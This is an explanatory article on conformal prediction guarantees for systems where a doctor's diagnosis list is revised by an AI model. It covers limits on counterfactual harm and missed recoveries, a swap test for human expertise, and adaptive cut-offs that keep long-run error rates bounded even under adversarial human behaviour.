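# Distribution-free guarantees for systems that include a person as a black box

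## What is a distribution-free guarantee, and what makes a person a black box?

A distribution-free guarantee is a statistical statement that holds whatever probability distribution the data come from. The best-known guarantees of this kind apply to prediction procedures that return a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, and they concern how often the set contains the true answer. Researchers have recently extended the idea to systems in which a person and an AI model work on the same case.

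Suppose a doctor at a hospital examines a patient and lists two possible diagnoses. An AI model takes the patient's record and the doctor's list and returns a revised list, which may drop one of her diagnoses, keep both or add a third. The hospital wants a guarantee about the revised list, for instance that it will contain the true diagnosis for at least nine patients in ten. It has no theory of how the doctor arrives at her two diagnoses, and would prefer a guarantee that doesn't require one.

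Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) simulated a version of this case in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, using DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records. In place of a real doctor's proposal, they used the top two entries in each record's list of likely diagnoses. These short lists contained the true diagnosis for 87% of the patients. That figure describes existing records, but the hospital is asking about future patients.

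### Sets, scores and the order of the cases

Write X for what the record shows about a patient and Y for the true diagnosis. The doctor's list is the human set, H, and the revised list is the machine set, C. Both are prediction sets, meaning sets of candidate answers that should contain the true one. The coverage of a set is the probability that it does. With a target error rate α, the hospital's demand reads

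P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α,

and here α is 0.1. A list of every known disease would meet the demand and help nobody, so a good procedure must also keep its sets small. The idea is older than machine learning. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) traces prediction sets to statistical work of the 1940s and their modern form, conformal prediction, to papers from 1999 onwards.

Conformal prediction selects candidate answers for the set by their nonconformity score, a number that is high when the answer fits the case badly according to the model. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer. If the model gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of bronchitis and 10% of a pulmonary embolism, the scores are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.90. Answers with low enough scores enter the set, so the next step is to choose the cut-off.

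That choice assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases, past and future, doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed set of records. The assumption fails if the old cases all date from July and the new patient arrives during a January flu epidemic, because a case's position in the sequence then carries information about what kind of case it is.

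### A prediction set from 99 old cases

Suppose the hospital has 99 past cases with known diagnoses. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a textbook account of split conformal prediction, which works as follows.

1. Fix a model and a score without using any of the 99 cases.
2. For each of the 99 cases, compute the score of the diagnosis that turned out to be true.
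3. Sort these 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The general rule for n cases is the rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up; here it gives 0.9 × 100 = 90.
5. For a new patient, score every candidate diagnosis and put into the set each one whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off comes out at 0.80, the patient above gets a set with pneumonia and bronchitis in it, and the embolism stays out.

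The proof that this reaches 90% coverage uses the score of the new patient's true diagnosis. Nobody knows that diagnosis yet, but its score and the 99 old ones make 100. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, so are their scores, and without ties the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The true diagnosis is in the set exactly when its score is no higher than the 90th smallest old score. That happens when at most 89 old scores are below it, which means it is among the 90 smallest of the 100. The probability of this is 90%, and ties can only raise it.

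The proof doesn't require a good model. It uses only the order of the model's scores, and the 99 old scores already reflect any errors the model makes. If a model assigns scores at random, the cut-off lands near the top of the range, about nine candidates in ten fall below it, and the set contains roughly 90% of all the diagnoses in the catalogue. That list is worthless even though the coverage guarantee holds, and a better model would produce shorter lists with the same guarantee.

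Step 1 matters because a model trained on the 99 cases would probably fit them better than it fits a new case, so the old scores would be too low and the cut-off too strict. With a 10% target, the method also needs at least nine old cases to exclude any candidate. With only eight, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the convention is to set it at infinity and return every candidate.

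"Distribution-free" here means that the hospital need not assume its data follow a bell curve or any other particular family of distributions, and that the result holds at any sample size. The hospital must still assume that its cases are exchangeable. Some methods avoid this assumption by adjusting the cut-off after every case, and their guarantee is about the long-run error rate over any sequence of cases.

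The 90% is also an average over patients and over which 99 cases the hospital happened to collect, which is why textbooks call it marginal coverage. It doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for patients with rare diseases. If four patients in five have common illnesses, the sets could cover those patients at 95% and the rest at 70%, and coverage would still be 90% overall.

### Two meanings of calibration

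Statisticians call the 99 old cases the calibration set, and choosing the cut-off from them is threshold calibration. "Calibration" also has a different meaning. A model's probabilities are calibrated if 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% probability of pneumonia have pneumonia, and the same is true for every other probability it outputs.

Either can be present without the other. A very overconfident model still yields valid prediction sets after threshold calibration, because the threshold is set from past scores that reflect the overconfidence. Conversely, if a fifth of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, a model that outputs 20% for every patient has perfectly calibrated probabilities but can't distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't.

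Calibration and coverage also differ in how they guide decisions. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* restates the known result that, given calibrated probabilities, a person who wants the best average outcome can do no better than to act as if they were true. Coverage has no ready-made rule like this, so the paper derives one by looking for the decision that does best under the worst distribution consistent with the coverage guarantee.

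Calibrated probabilities are much harder to certify than coverage, then, even though they would seem the better thing to promise. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model states and how often the outcome occurs when it states that probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a model's outputs vary continuously, any upper bound on this error that is valid for every distribution must, with high probability, be at least as large as the model's average miss on individual outcomes. More data do not shrink that miss. Sorting the outputs into a fixed number of bins and replacing each output with the observed frequency in its bin avoids this problem but makes the probabilities coarser. Coverage can be guaranteed without such a change, which partly explains why guarantees for human-AI systems are mostly about sets.

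### What the black box contains

Most writing on the subject treats the machine as the black box. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (2026), for example, describes prediction sets as wrapping around a black-box machine learning model. But the rank argument also works when the black box includes a person. Suppose each case consists of the patient's record, the doctor's list and the true diagnosis, and the score depends on the list, for example by treating a diagnosis more leniently if the doctor named it. If these triples are exchangeable, the scores are too, and the same proof applies without any assumptions about how the doctor or the model works internally.

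Noorani and colleagues use the term in this sense in their 2025 paper. Their algorithm receives the human set and no information about how the person made it. The doctor may have reasoned from physiology, remembered a similar patient or tossed a coin. (Their sets use two cut-offs, one for diagnoses on the doctor's list and another for the rest.)

Leaving a person unmodelled is a separate relaxation from letting her change. A doctor can follow a rule that nobody, not even she, could write down, and still follow it the same way every day for ten years. Because she is stable, though unmodelled, her lists from last year are a fair sample of her lists this year, and split conformal prediction can handle her. It can also handle a rota of very different doctors if chance decides who sees which patient in the same way before and after calibration. It does not work if a hospital collects its 99 calibration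 cases from one consultant and then hands the system to the junior staff.

Now suppose the doctor changes because of the machine. She notices that it is good at skin conditions and stops thinking hard about them, expecting it to catch whatever she leaves out. Her lists get worse for exactly those patients. Where the score depends on her list, true diagnoses begin to score higher than they used to, and more than 10% of them may land above a cut-off that was right for her lists in the spring. Noorani and colleagues call this human-to-AI adaptation and point out that it can also be well meant. A doctor might learn to offer longer lists where the machine is weak and shorter ones where it is strong. Exchangeability fails in both cases.

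A guarantee said to make "no assumptions about the person" may still assume that the person's behaviour doesn't change. The introduction to the 2025 paper describes its sets as free of assumptions about human behaviour, but the guarantee it proves for a fixed calibration set requires the new triple, including the doctor's list, to be exchangeable with the old ones. This assumes that the doctor's behaviour stays the same from the old cases to the new one. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is fragile and adds a second algorithm for when it fails. The follow-up, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), lists treating the human as "a complete black box" and validity under arbitrary shifts in human behaviour as two separate departures from earlier work.

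### Where the person stands

What a guarantee can be about depends on which of four positions the person holds in relation to the machine's output. One doctor may hold several of these positions in a single afternoon.

In the hospital case, the doctor writes her list of diagnoses before the machine starts work, so nothing the machine does for this patient can change it. We can therefore compare her list with the machine's set and promise, for example, that the machine will rarely drop a true diagnosis that she had listed.

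She may instead act after the machine, receiving a prediction set from it and then choosing a diagnosis herself. Most earlier research on prediction sets as decision aids studies this arrangement. The set's coverage does not depend on her here, provided that her decisions do not affect which patients arrive later. The 90% guarantee holds even if she changes her habits daily, because it concerns only the set, which was complete before she looked at it. The guarantee does not extend to the diagnosis she then picks.

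Both orders occur in practice. The randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate* gave some clinicians an AI system as a first opinion and others as a second opinion, and compared both groups with clinicians using conventional resources. Average diagnostic scores were 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the AI went first and 6.8 points higher when it went second. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The order matters to a statistician even if it has little effect on clinicians' scores, because it determines whether the human set is an input to the machine or a response to it.

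The third position is repeated exchange. In the protocol of the 2026 paper by Noorani and colleagues, the person sends a set and a message, the machine replies with its own set and message, and they continue until the person chooses to stop. The machine's first set can therefore influence the person's second. This makes old conversations a poor basis for choosing a cut-off, because a different cut-off would have produced different machine sets and, quite possibly, different conversations.

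Finally, the person may be the source of the correct answers. Calibration requires true diagnoses, and in many hospitals the diagnosis treated as true is the one a senior doctor wrote in the file. Coverage then means agreement with that doctor. If she saw the machine's prediction set before writing her diagnosis, the machine has influenced the standard used to evaluate it. Synthetic records such as DDXPlus avoid this problem because the diagnosis comes with the record.

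### The alternative: describing the person

The older and more common approach is to assume how the person behaves and derive results from that assumption. In Bayesian accounts, she holds probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule when the machine gives her information. In work on agreement, which goes back to Robert Aumann in 1976, two parties exchange beliefs or preferred actions until they converge. Noorani and colleagues object that this requires people to report things that a doctor with a list of two diagnoses doesn't, and that it treats person and machine as equals even though only the person is responsible for the outcome.

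Choice models instead describe how a person picks from a set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses two extremes, an expert who recognises the true answer whenever the set contains it and a guesser who picks from the set at random. Suppose every set holds three diagnoses and coverage is 90%. The expert is then right for 90% of patients and the guesser for 30%. A choice model extends the guarantee from the set to the decision, which is what the patient cares about, but the guarantee on the decision holds only if the model is correct. Most doctors presumably fall somewhere between the expert and the guesser, so neither figure is guaranteed for them, although the set's 90% coverage still is.

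## What can be promised about a person who is unmodelled but does not change?

As long as a doctor keeps working the way she did when the hospital collected its data, her response is one more column in that data, exchangeable across cases jointly with the record and the true diagnosis. A model of how she reaches her response might make the prediction sets smaller, but the guarantees hold without one.

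### Testing doctor and machine as one unit

The crudest promise does not depend on how doctor and machine divide the work. The hospital defines a failure, for example a wrong final diagnosis after the doctor has read the machine's suggestions. It then draws 300 patients at random, has doctor and machine handle them as usual, and counts the failures. If the cases are independent and each fails with the same unknown probability p, the count follows a binomial distribution, however the doctor and machine interact.

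Suppose the hospital sees no failures in 300 cases. A team with a true failure rate of 1% would achieve this only 4.9% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), and a team with a higher rate would achieve it less often. The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n cases without a failure, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such cases. After k failures, the bound is the largest p that would still produce k or fewer failures at least 5% of the time. With three failures in 300 cases, it rises from 1% to about 2.6%.

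This bound is exact at any sample size. Unlike a coverage guarantee, it can also apply to the doctor's decision, because the hospital can count wrong final diagnoses as failures.

Such a test usually goes wrong in the sampling. If the hospital employs 200 doctors but three volunteers saw all 300 patients, the bound applies only to those three. If the supplier updates the model the week after the test, the bound doesn't cover doctors working with the new version. The test also has no setting the hospital can adjust, unlike a prediction set, which has a cut-off. If the bound comes out at 8% and the hospital wanted 2%, the hospital has to change something and test again on fresh cases.

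### Two limits on what the machine may do to her list

When the doctor writes a list H before the machine issues its own set C, a plain coverage guarantee for C does not prevent the machine from omitting true diagnoses that she had listed. If her lists contain the true diagnosis for 80 patients in 100 and the machine's sets contain it for 90, the ten patients the machine misses could all be among her 80. The machine would then omit the true diagnosis for one in eight of the patients she had right, while still meeting its 90% target.

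Noorani and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, replace the single target with two:

P(Y ∉ C | Y ∈ H) ≤ ε

P(Y ∈ C | Y ∉ H) ≥ 1 − δ

The upper line limits counterfactual harm, which occurs when the machine drops a true diagnosis that the doctor had listed. The lower line requires complementarity, the machine's recovery of true diagnoses that she had missed. If the hospital chooses ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the machine may drop at most 5% of the true diagnoses on her lists and must recover at least 70% of those she left out.

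Returning her list unchanged would satisfy the limit on harm but recover nothing. Returning the whole catalogue of diseases would satisfy both limits, so the problem is to find the rule with the smallest average set size among those that satisfy both.

### Why two cut-offs are enough

The paper gives a short proof that the best rule has a very simple form, although the search for it looks hard because a rule may assign any subset of diseases to any patient.

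If a disease can be partly in the set, say 40%, then the average size and both limits are linear in these fractions, and the standard method of Lagrange multipliers applies. It assigns a weight to each limit, λ₁ for keeping a true diagnosis that the doctor listed and λ₂ for recovering one that she missed. Adding disease y to the set of a patient with record x increases the set's size by one. The expected gain is the probability p(y | x) that y is true, multiplied by λ₁ if y is on her list and by λ₂ if it isn't. Each disease can now be judged separately. It should go in fully if the gain is at least one and stay out otherwise, so no fractions remain.

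Dividing by the price turns this into a minimum probability, 1/λ₁ for listed diseases and 1/λ₂ for the rest. With the score s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x), the minimum probabilities become two cut-offs:

y enters C if s(x, y) ≤ b and y is on her list, or if s(x, y) ≤ a and y is not,

where b = 1 − 1/λ₁ and a = 1 − 1/λ₂.

Suppose the weights are 20 and 5, which give b = 0.95 and a = 0.80, and a patient's scores are 0.40 for pneumonia, 0.75 for bronchitis and 0.90 for pulmonary embolism. The final set includes pneumonia and bronchitis whether or not the doctor listed them, but it includes the embolism only if she did. Listing a disease lowers the probability it needs for inclusion from 20% to 5%, so a listed disease with a 3% probability is still excluded.

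The theorem assumes that p(y | x) is known and that the doctor's list is a function of the same record x that the machine receives. If she has learned something from the patient that is not in the record, her list is itself evidence about the diagnosis, and the ideal score would use the probability given both the record and the list. The derivation is otherwise the same. A machine that scores from the record alone can then return longer sets than necessary, but the limits on harm and missed diagnoses still hold, because the calibration step enforces them whether or not the score is ideal.

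### Choosing the cut-offs from 200 old cases

In practice the hospital has a model's scores and a file of past cases. Suppose the file has 200 cases, each with a record, the doctor's list and the true diagnosis, and her list contained the true diagnosis in 160 of them. The offline algorithm of Noorani and colleagues runs split conformal prediction separately on those 160 cases and on the other 40.

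For the 160 cases, the hospital sorts the scores of the true diagnoses and uses the one with rank ⌈0.95 × 161⌉ = 153 as b, the cut-off for listed diagnoses. For the 40 cases that she missed, it uses the score with rank ⌈0.7 × 41⌉ = 29 as a, the cut-off for unlisted diagnoses. For a new patient, the hospital compares the score of each candidate diagnosis with b if the diagnosis is on her list and with a if it is not.

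The hospital doesn't need to know whether the new patient belongs with the 160 or the 40, and it can't, since that depends on the true diagnosis. If the true diagnosis is on her list, it is tested against the cut-off b, and the case is exchangeable with the 160 whose true diagnosis was also listed. By the rank argument, it passes with probability at least 153/161, or 95.0%. If the true diagnosis is missing from her list, it is tested against a and passes with probability at least 29/41, or 70.7%. If no scores are tied, these probabilities are exact, so the sets contain little slack. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover such group-by-group calibration as Mondrian conformal prediction.

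Overall coverage is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often her lists contain the truth and how often they miss it. If her lists contain the truth for about 80% of future patients, as they did in the file, the revised sets contain it for at least about 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

The algorithm does not require b to be the more lenient cut-off. Suppose the diagnoses that the doctor gets right are mostly obvious ones, to which the model gives low scores. A strict b may then be enough to keep 95% of them. The diagnoses she misses may be hard for the model too, in which case recovering 70% of them takes a very loose a. The machine would then add an unlisted disease at some scores where it would drop a listed one. This is statistically sound but probably not what the doctor would expect.

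A good doctor also makes the second cut-off harder to estimate. If her lists had contained the correct disease in 198 of the 200 cases, there would be only two misses, and a 70% target needs at least three. The cut-off would then be infinite, so the set would include every disease she did not list.

Even with 40 misses, the promised 70% is an average over possible calibration files, as with plain coverage. If the cases are independent, the recovery rate from a given file of 40 has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so a hospital could easily end up at 62% or 78%. For the larger group, the standard deviation is under two points. Coverage given a particular set of calibration cases is called training-conditional coverage. A hospital that cares more about its own missed diagnoses than about an average over hypothetical hospitals should collect more misses for calibration,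 or set δ lower than it needs.

### What the doctor's list is worth

Noorani and colleagues tried the offline algorithm on ImageNet-16H, a dataset of 32,431 answers from people who sorted 1,200 photographs, distorted by four levels of noise, into 16 categories. For each image, the researchers pooled several people's answers and used the one or two most frequent labels as the human set. The machine was an ordinary image classifier. For the synthetic patients of DDXPlus, the record's short list again served as the human set, and the machine was an OpenAI language model, either GPT-4o or the stronger GPT-5. The "machine alone" comparison is standard conformal prediction without the human set, tuned to about the same coverage.

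| Task and human set | Human set alone | Revised set | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, heavy noise, one label | 72.5%, size 1.00 | 88.2%, size 1.36 | 88.3%, size 1.48 |
| Images, heavy noise, two labels | 80.1%, size 2.00 | 90.2%, size 1.49 | 90.7%, size 1.65 |
| Images, lighter noise, one label | 92.6%, size 1.00 | 97.6%, size 1.43 | 97.6%, size 2.27 |
| Patients, two diagnoses, GPT-5 | 87%, size 1.95 | 93%, size 1.65 | 93%, size 1.95 |
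| Patients, two diagnoses, GPT-4o | 87%, size 1.95 | 93%, size 3.14 | 90%, size 9.12 |

The percentages are coverage and the sizes are averages. With two labels per image, or with GPT-5, the revised sets are shorter than the human sets and contain the right answer more often. With GPT-4o they also contain the right answer more often, but they are longer, because a weak model cannot identify which diagnoses to prune and has to add several to recover one. The human list helps most when the model is weak. At a slightly more demanding setting, GPT-4o alone needed sets of 22 diagnoses on average to reach 93% coverage, while sets built on the human list reached 94% with fewer than four.

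The preprint's notation for these figures is muddled. Its table gives ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.70 for the heavily distorted images. If δ were the permitted rate of missed recoveries, as in the definition above, coverage with two labels should be near 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%. The reported coverage is 90.2%, which fits if 0.70 is the required recovery rate, or 1 − δ in the definition above. The proof in the appendix also uses δ to mean the required recovery rate.

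The experiments are better evidence about set sizes than about people. The offline tests split the data at random into calibration and test cases, which guarantees exchangeability, so the coverage was expected to meet its targets. No doctor took part in the medical task, and the "person" in the image task is a small group of people. Real lists from one doctor might be more or less useful than these stand-ins, but the two limits would still hold for her if she did not change.

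### Does the doctor know anything the inputs lack?

These guarantees hold even if the doctor knows nothing. A separate question is whether her judgement adds information that a better model could not extract from the same inputs. This question can also be answered without modelling her.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) test the hypothesis that the outcome Y and an expert's prediction Ŷ are independent given X, the inputs available to an algorithm. This means that among patients with identical recorded inputs, the expert's prediction gives no information about who will fare badly. If the data contradict this, the expert must be using something that isn't in X.

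Comparing an expert's accuracy with an algorithm's does not show whether she has information the algorithm lacks. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity, an unrecorded one and noise. The algorithm can estimate the recorded quantity precisely. The expert notices only whether each quantity is high or low, and she is inconsistent. She may be far less accurate than the algorithm and still be the only source of information about the unrecorded quantity.

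The test works with pairs of patients who have identical inputs. It creates an artificial dataset by swapping the expert's two predictions within each pair with probability one half, and repeats this to produce, say, 1,000 datasets. If the hypothesis is true, the two predictions in a pair are interchangeable, so the real dataset is exchangeable with the artificial ones and her real error count should have a random rank among theirs. If she made fewer errors in the real dataset than in nearly all the artificial ones, chance is a poor explanation. Conformal prediction relies on the same rank argument. Because the test only swaps her predictions, it can be run without knowing how she makes them.

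Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at the emergency departments of three American hospitals. The doctors' predictions were their decisions to admit or discharge. A bad outcome meant an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The inputs were the nine patient characteristics used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk for these patients.

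The doctors' accuracy did not look impressive. They admitted 86% of patients, while about 42% of all patients went on to have a bad outcome. Their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%.

The swap test gave a different result. Most of the 1,000 pairs with identical inputs were uninformative, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had fared alike. In 44 pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those pairs, they had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. The reported p-value is below 0.001, about the smallest possible with 1,000 artificial datasets.

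In a smaller run with 100 pairs, six were informative and the doctors were right in five. Under the hypothesis, each of the six is a fair coin toss, so the doctors would be right in all six with probability 1/64 and in exactly five with probability 6/64. The test splits ties with the real result evenly, so the p-value should be near 1/64 + 3/64 = 0.063. The paper reports 0.061, which is not low enough to reject the hypothesis. A failure to reject may just mean that there were too few informative pairs.

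As an example of what the doctors might have known, Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. They may not be in the patient's electronic record either, but a doctor can ask about them. However, the result holds only relative to the nine inputs. A model that also used the medication list and the nurses' notes might recover much of what the doctors knew, and the test would have to be run again with those inputs.

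The outcomes pose a more awkward problem, because a specialist may stop a bleed in an admitted patient that would have stopped by itself at home. That patient counts as a bad outcome, and the doctor who admitted her gets credit for foresight. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is considerably smaller in these hospitals because someone other than the emergency doctor decides on the intervention. They also acknowledge that the test doesn't account for predictions that influence the outcome. Such an effect would have to be strong to explain the whole result of 42 pairs against 2, but the data don't rule out that it explains part of it.

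Patients often have identical inputs when the data contain nine coarse characteristics, but rarely when they contain hundreds of precise measurements. The test can pair similar patients instead, but this requires assuming that the expert's predictions are distributed in nearly the same way for nearly identical patients. The audit therefore leaves the expert entirely unmodelled only where exact matches exist. Pairing similar patients raises the false-positive rate by at most 1 − (1 − e)ᴸ, where L is the number of pairs and e measures how far the worst pair departs from a fair swap. With 100 pairs and e = 0.0001, the increase is at most about one percentage point. With 1,000 pairs and e = 0.001, it could be up to 63 points, which makes the guarantee worthless.

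A positive result is necessary for team complementarity, in which person and machine together are more accurate than either alone, but someone still has to find a way to use what the person knows. A follow-up paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur et al., 2024), reports that human judgement can improve algorithmic predictions for some cases, which one can identify in advance. In an X-ray task, these were nearly 30% of the patients.

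### How the promise expires

Every result so far holds for the doctor as she was when the hospital collected its data. Noorani and colleagues (2026) explain that calibration on old cases works in a single round because the machine can't change a list she has already written. But the machine can influence her list for the next patient, which is how human-to-AI adaptation begins.

Her habits may start to change on the day the system goes live. If the 200 calibration lists date from before that, she wrote them expecting no help, whereas she now knows that a machine will revise her lists. Collecting the lists while a provisional version is running would be better, although a later change of cut-off may change her habits again.

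The promise can fail even when the doctor misses fewer diagnoses. Suppose that in the earlier 200 cases the machine kept 152 of the 160 true diagnoses that she listed and recovered 28 of the 40 that she missed. She now starts to write longer lists, which catch 20 of the 40. These will tend to be the more plausible ones, so assume the machine used to recover 18 of them. It recovers ten of the 20 that she still misses. Its recovery rate has fallen from 70% to 50%, which breaks the promise, because the diagnoses that were easier to recover are now on her lists. If the cut-off for listed diagnoses is the more lenient one, the revised sets still contain the truth at least as often as before.

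Patients can also end up worse off while both promises hold. If her lists contain the truth for only 60% of patients instead of 80%, and the machine somehow still meets both limits, guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%.

Noorani and colleagues simulated such changes in their 2025 paper, with frozen cut-offs as a baseline. In one image experiment, they set the frozen cut-offs on human sets with one label, then ran them on a stream of cases whose sets had two labels and later three. In other image experiments, the noise level changed over the stream, or the test images came from categories absent from calibration. For the synthetic patients, they set the cut-offs on people aged 1 to 30, then went through the rest in order of age. In both the image and patient experiments, the frozen version drifted away from its targets and did not recover, while a version that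 adjusted its cut-offs after each case stayed close to them.

These were severe tests for the frozen version because its calibration data differed from the stream from the start. The switch from two labels to three was also programmed, and no person in the experiment was reacting to a machine. The simulation does not measure how fast real doctors drift or in which direction. A hospital with frozen cut-offs would need to know this to tell how long its guarantee lasts.

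## How can a guarantee hold when the person may do anything?

A hospital that doesn't know how fast its doctors will drift can adjust its cut-offs as it goes. If it learns the true diagnosis after each case, it can raise the cut-off after an error and lower it slightly otherwise. The long-run error rate then approaches its target whatever the doctors do. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and uses no probability.

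### A cut-off that moves after every case

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this idea for prediction sets that a machine makes alone. With a 10% target, split conformal prediction uses roughly the 90th percentile of the old scores as its cut-off. The paper's method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed 10% with a working level that changes after every case. With the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.55%, which raises the cut-off and makes the next set longer. A hit raises the level by 0.05 points and makes the next set shorter. Nine hits undo one miss, so the level can only hold steady if about one case in ten is a miss.

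If the working level falls below zero, the set includes every candidate, so a miss is impossible. If it rises above 100%, the set is empty, so a miss is certain. In both cases the next update moves the level back toward the range from zero to 100%.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices. They predicted how much a stock would move each trading day, using a standard volatility model refitted to the previous 1,250 days, and compared the adaptive version, whose level moves, with a version whose level was fixed at 10%. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the fixed version failed to cover the price swings of the 2008 financial crisis, even though it also took its percentiles from the latest 1,250 scores. The adaptive version's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would by chance if each day had an independent 10% risk of a miss. They chose the four stocks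 in their main comparison because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all twelve they examined.

### The proof, line by line

Noorani and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, apply the same kind of update to the two cut-offs in the hospital case, b for diagnoses on the doctor's list and a for all others. They move the cut-offs directly instead of adjusting a percentile. The doctor writes her list, the machine returns its set, and then the true diagnosis comes in. Each case changes only one of the cut-offs:

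- If the true diagnosis was on her list, b rises by η(1 − ε) if the machine dropped it and falls by ηε if the machine kept it.
- If the true diagnosis was not on her list, a rises by η(1 − δ) if the machine failed to recover it and falls by ηδ if the machine recovered it.

Here η is the step size, ε is the permitted rate of counterfactual harm, and δ is the permitted rate of missed recoveries. The proof is the same for both cut-offs, so we consider only b.

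Number the cases in which her list held the truth from 1 to N, and ignore the rest, since they leave b alone. Let e(i) be 1 if the machine dropped the true diagnosis in case i and 0 if it kept it. Both branches of the update for b then fit into one formula:

b(i + 1) = b(i) + η(e(i) − ε).

1. Add up all N updates. Every intermediate value of b appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to b(N + 1) − b(1) = η(E − εN), where E is the number of true diagnoses that the machine dropped from her lists.
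2. Divide by η. This gives E − εN = (b(N + 1) − b(1))/η. The left side is the excess, meaning the number of errors beyond what the target allows.
3. The cut-off never goes above 1 + η(1 − ε). It rises only after a drop, and a drop means that the true diagnosis scored above b. Scores are at most 1, so b was below 1 before the rise, and the rise adds η(1 − ε).
4. The cut-off never goes below −ηε. It falls only when the true diagnosis scored at or below b. Scores are at least 0, so b was at least 0 before the fall, and the fall subtracts ηε.
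5. If b starts between 0 and 1, the difference in line 2 is therefore at most 1 + η(1 − ε), and the share of true diagnoses that the machine drops satisfies

E/N ≤ ε + (1 + η(1 − ε))/(ηN).

With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the last term is about 21/N. After 400 cases in which her list held the truth, the machine has dropped it in at most about 10% of them, which is 5% plus a margin of about 5 percentage points. After 2,000 such cases, the margin is about 1 point.

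Line 2 also shows that we can get a running count of the errors relative to the target from the cut-off, without looking up individual cases. If b has risen from 0.80 to 0.90 with a step size of 0.05, the machine has made exactly two more errors than the target allows.

### Why the doctor may be an adversary

None of the five lines contains a probability, so the bound holds for every possible sequence of patients, lists and diagnoses. It still holds if the doctor learns from the machine, changes her mind, is replaced by a colleague or tries to make the machine fail.

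Suppose she does try to sabotage the machine, and that she can see the cut-off of 0.80 and somehow knows each true diagnosis in advance. She lists the truth only when its score is just above the cut-off, so the machine drops it. Each success raises the cut-off by 0.0475, and after five it stands at 1.0375. The machine now keeps everything on her list. She has to let it keep 16 true diagnoses before the cut-off is below 1 again, and even then she needs a patient whose true disease has a probability below 0.25% according to the model. In the long run she can make the machine drop no more than one listed truth in 20. Starting from 0.80, she can never cause more than 4.95 errors above the target in total, because the cut-off can't rise above 1.0475.

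She could stop after those five successes and never list a true diagnosis again. The machine would then have dropped every true diagnosis she ever listed, and the bound would still hold because N would stay at 5. The guarantee about harm becomes useful only as her lists keep containing the true diagnosis. The other cut-off applies to the patients whose true diagnoses she leaves out. With δ = 0.3, the machine must recover about 70% of those diagnoses in the long run, so even if her lists are always wrong, the long-run coverage of the machine's sets can't fall much below 70%.

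The guarantee on the recovery rate also takes more patients to tighten when the doctor is very good, because only her misses count toward it. If she misses the truth for one patient in 20, the hospital needs 8,000 patients to collect the 400 misses that bring the margin down to about 5 points.

The argument works for any stretch of cases. The range of b has width 1 + η, so the excess in any run of consecutive updates is at most (1 + η)/η, which is 21 here. The same limit applies to the excess errors after a doctor changes her habits, whether she does so in the first week or the tenth year.

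The bound limits only the share of errors over many cases, so it doesn't guarantee any single patient a 95% chance of avoiding an error. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 overview of the field, classes the online guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream of cases.

### One change of strategy, case by case

The table shows b over ten cases in which the doctor's list included the correct diagnosis, again with η = 0.05 and ε = 0.05. In the first four, she lists obvious diagnoses, to which the model gives low scores. From the fifth case on, she leaves the obvious diagnoses to the model and lists unlikely ones.

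| Case | Score of the true diagnosis | Cut-off before | Machine's action | Cut-off after | Excess errors so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.8000 | keeps it | 0.7975 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.7975 | keeps it | 0.7950 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.7950 | keeps it | 0.7925 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.7925 | keeps it | 0.7900 | −0.20 |
| 5 (new strategy) | 0.90 | 0.7900 | drops it | 0.8375 | 0.75 |
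| 6 | 0.88 | 0.8375 | drops it | 0.8850 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.8850 | drops it | 0.9325 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.9325 | keeps it | 0.9300 | 2.60 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.9300 | drops it | 0.9775 | 3.55 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.9775 | keeps it | 0.9750 | 3.50 |

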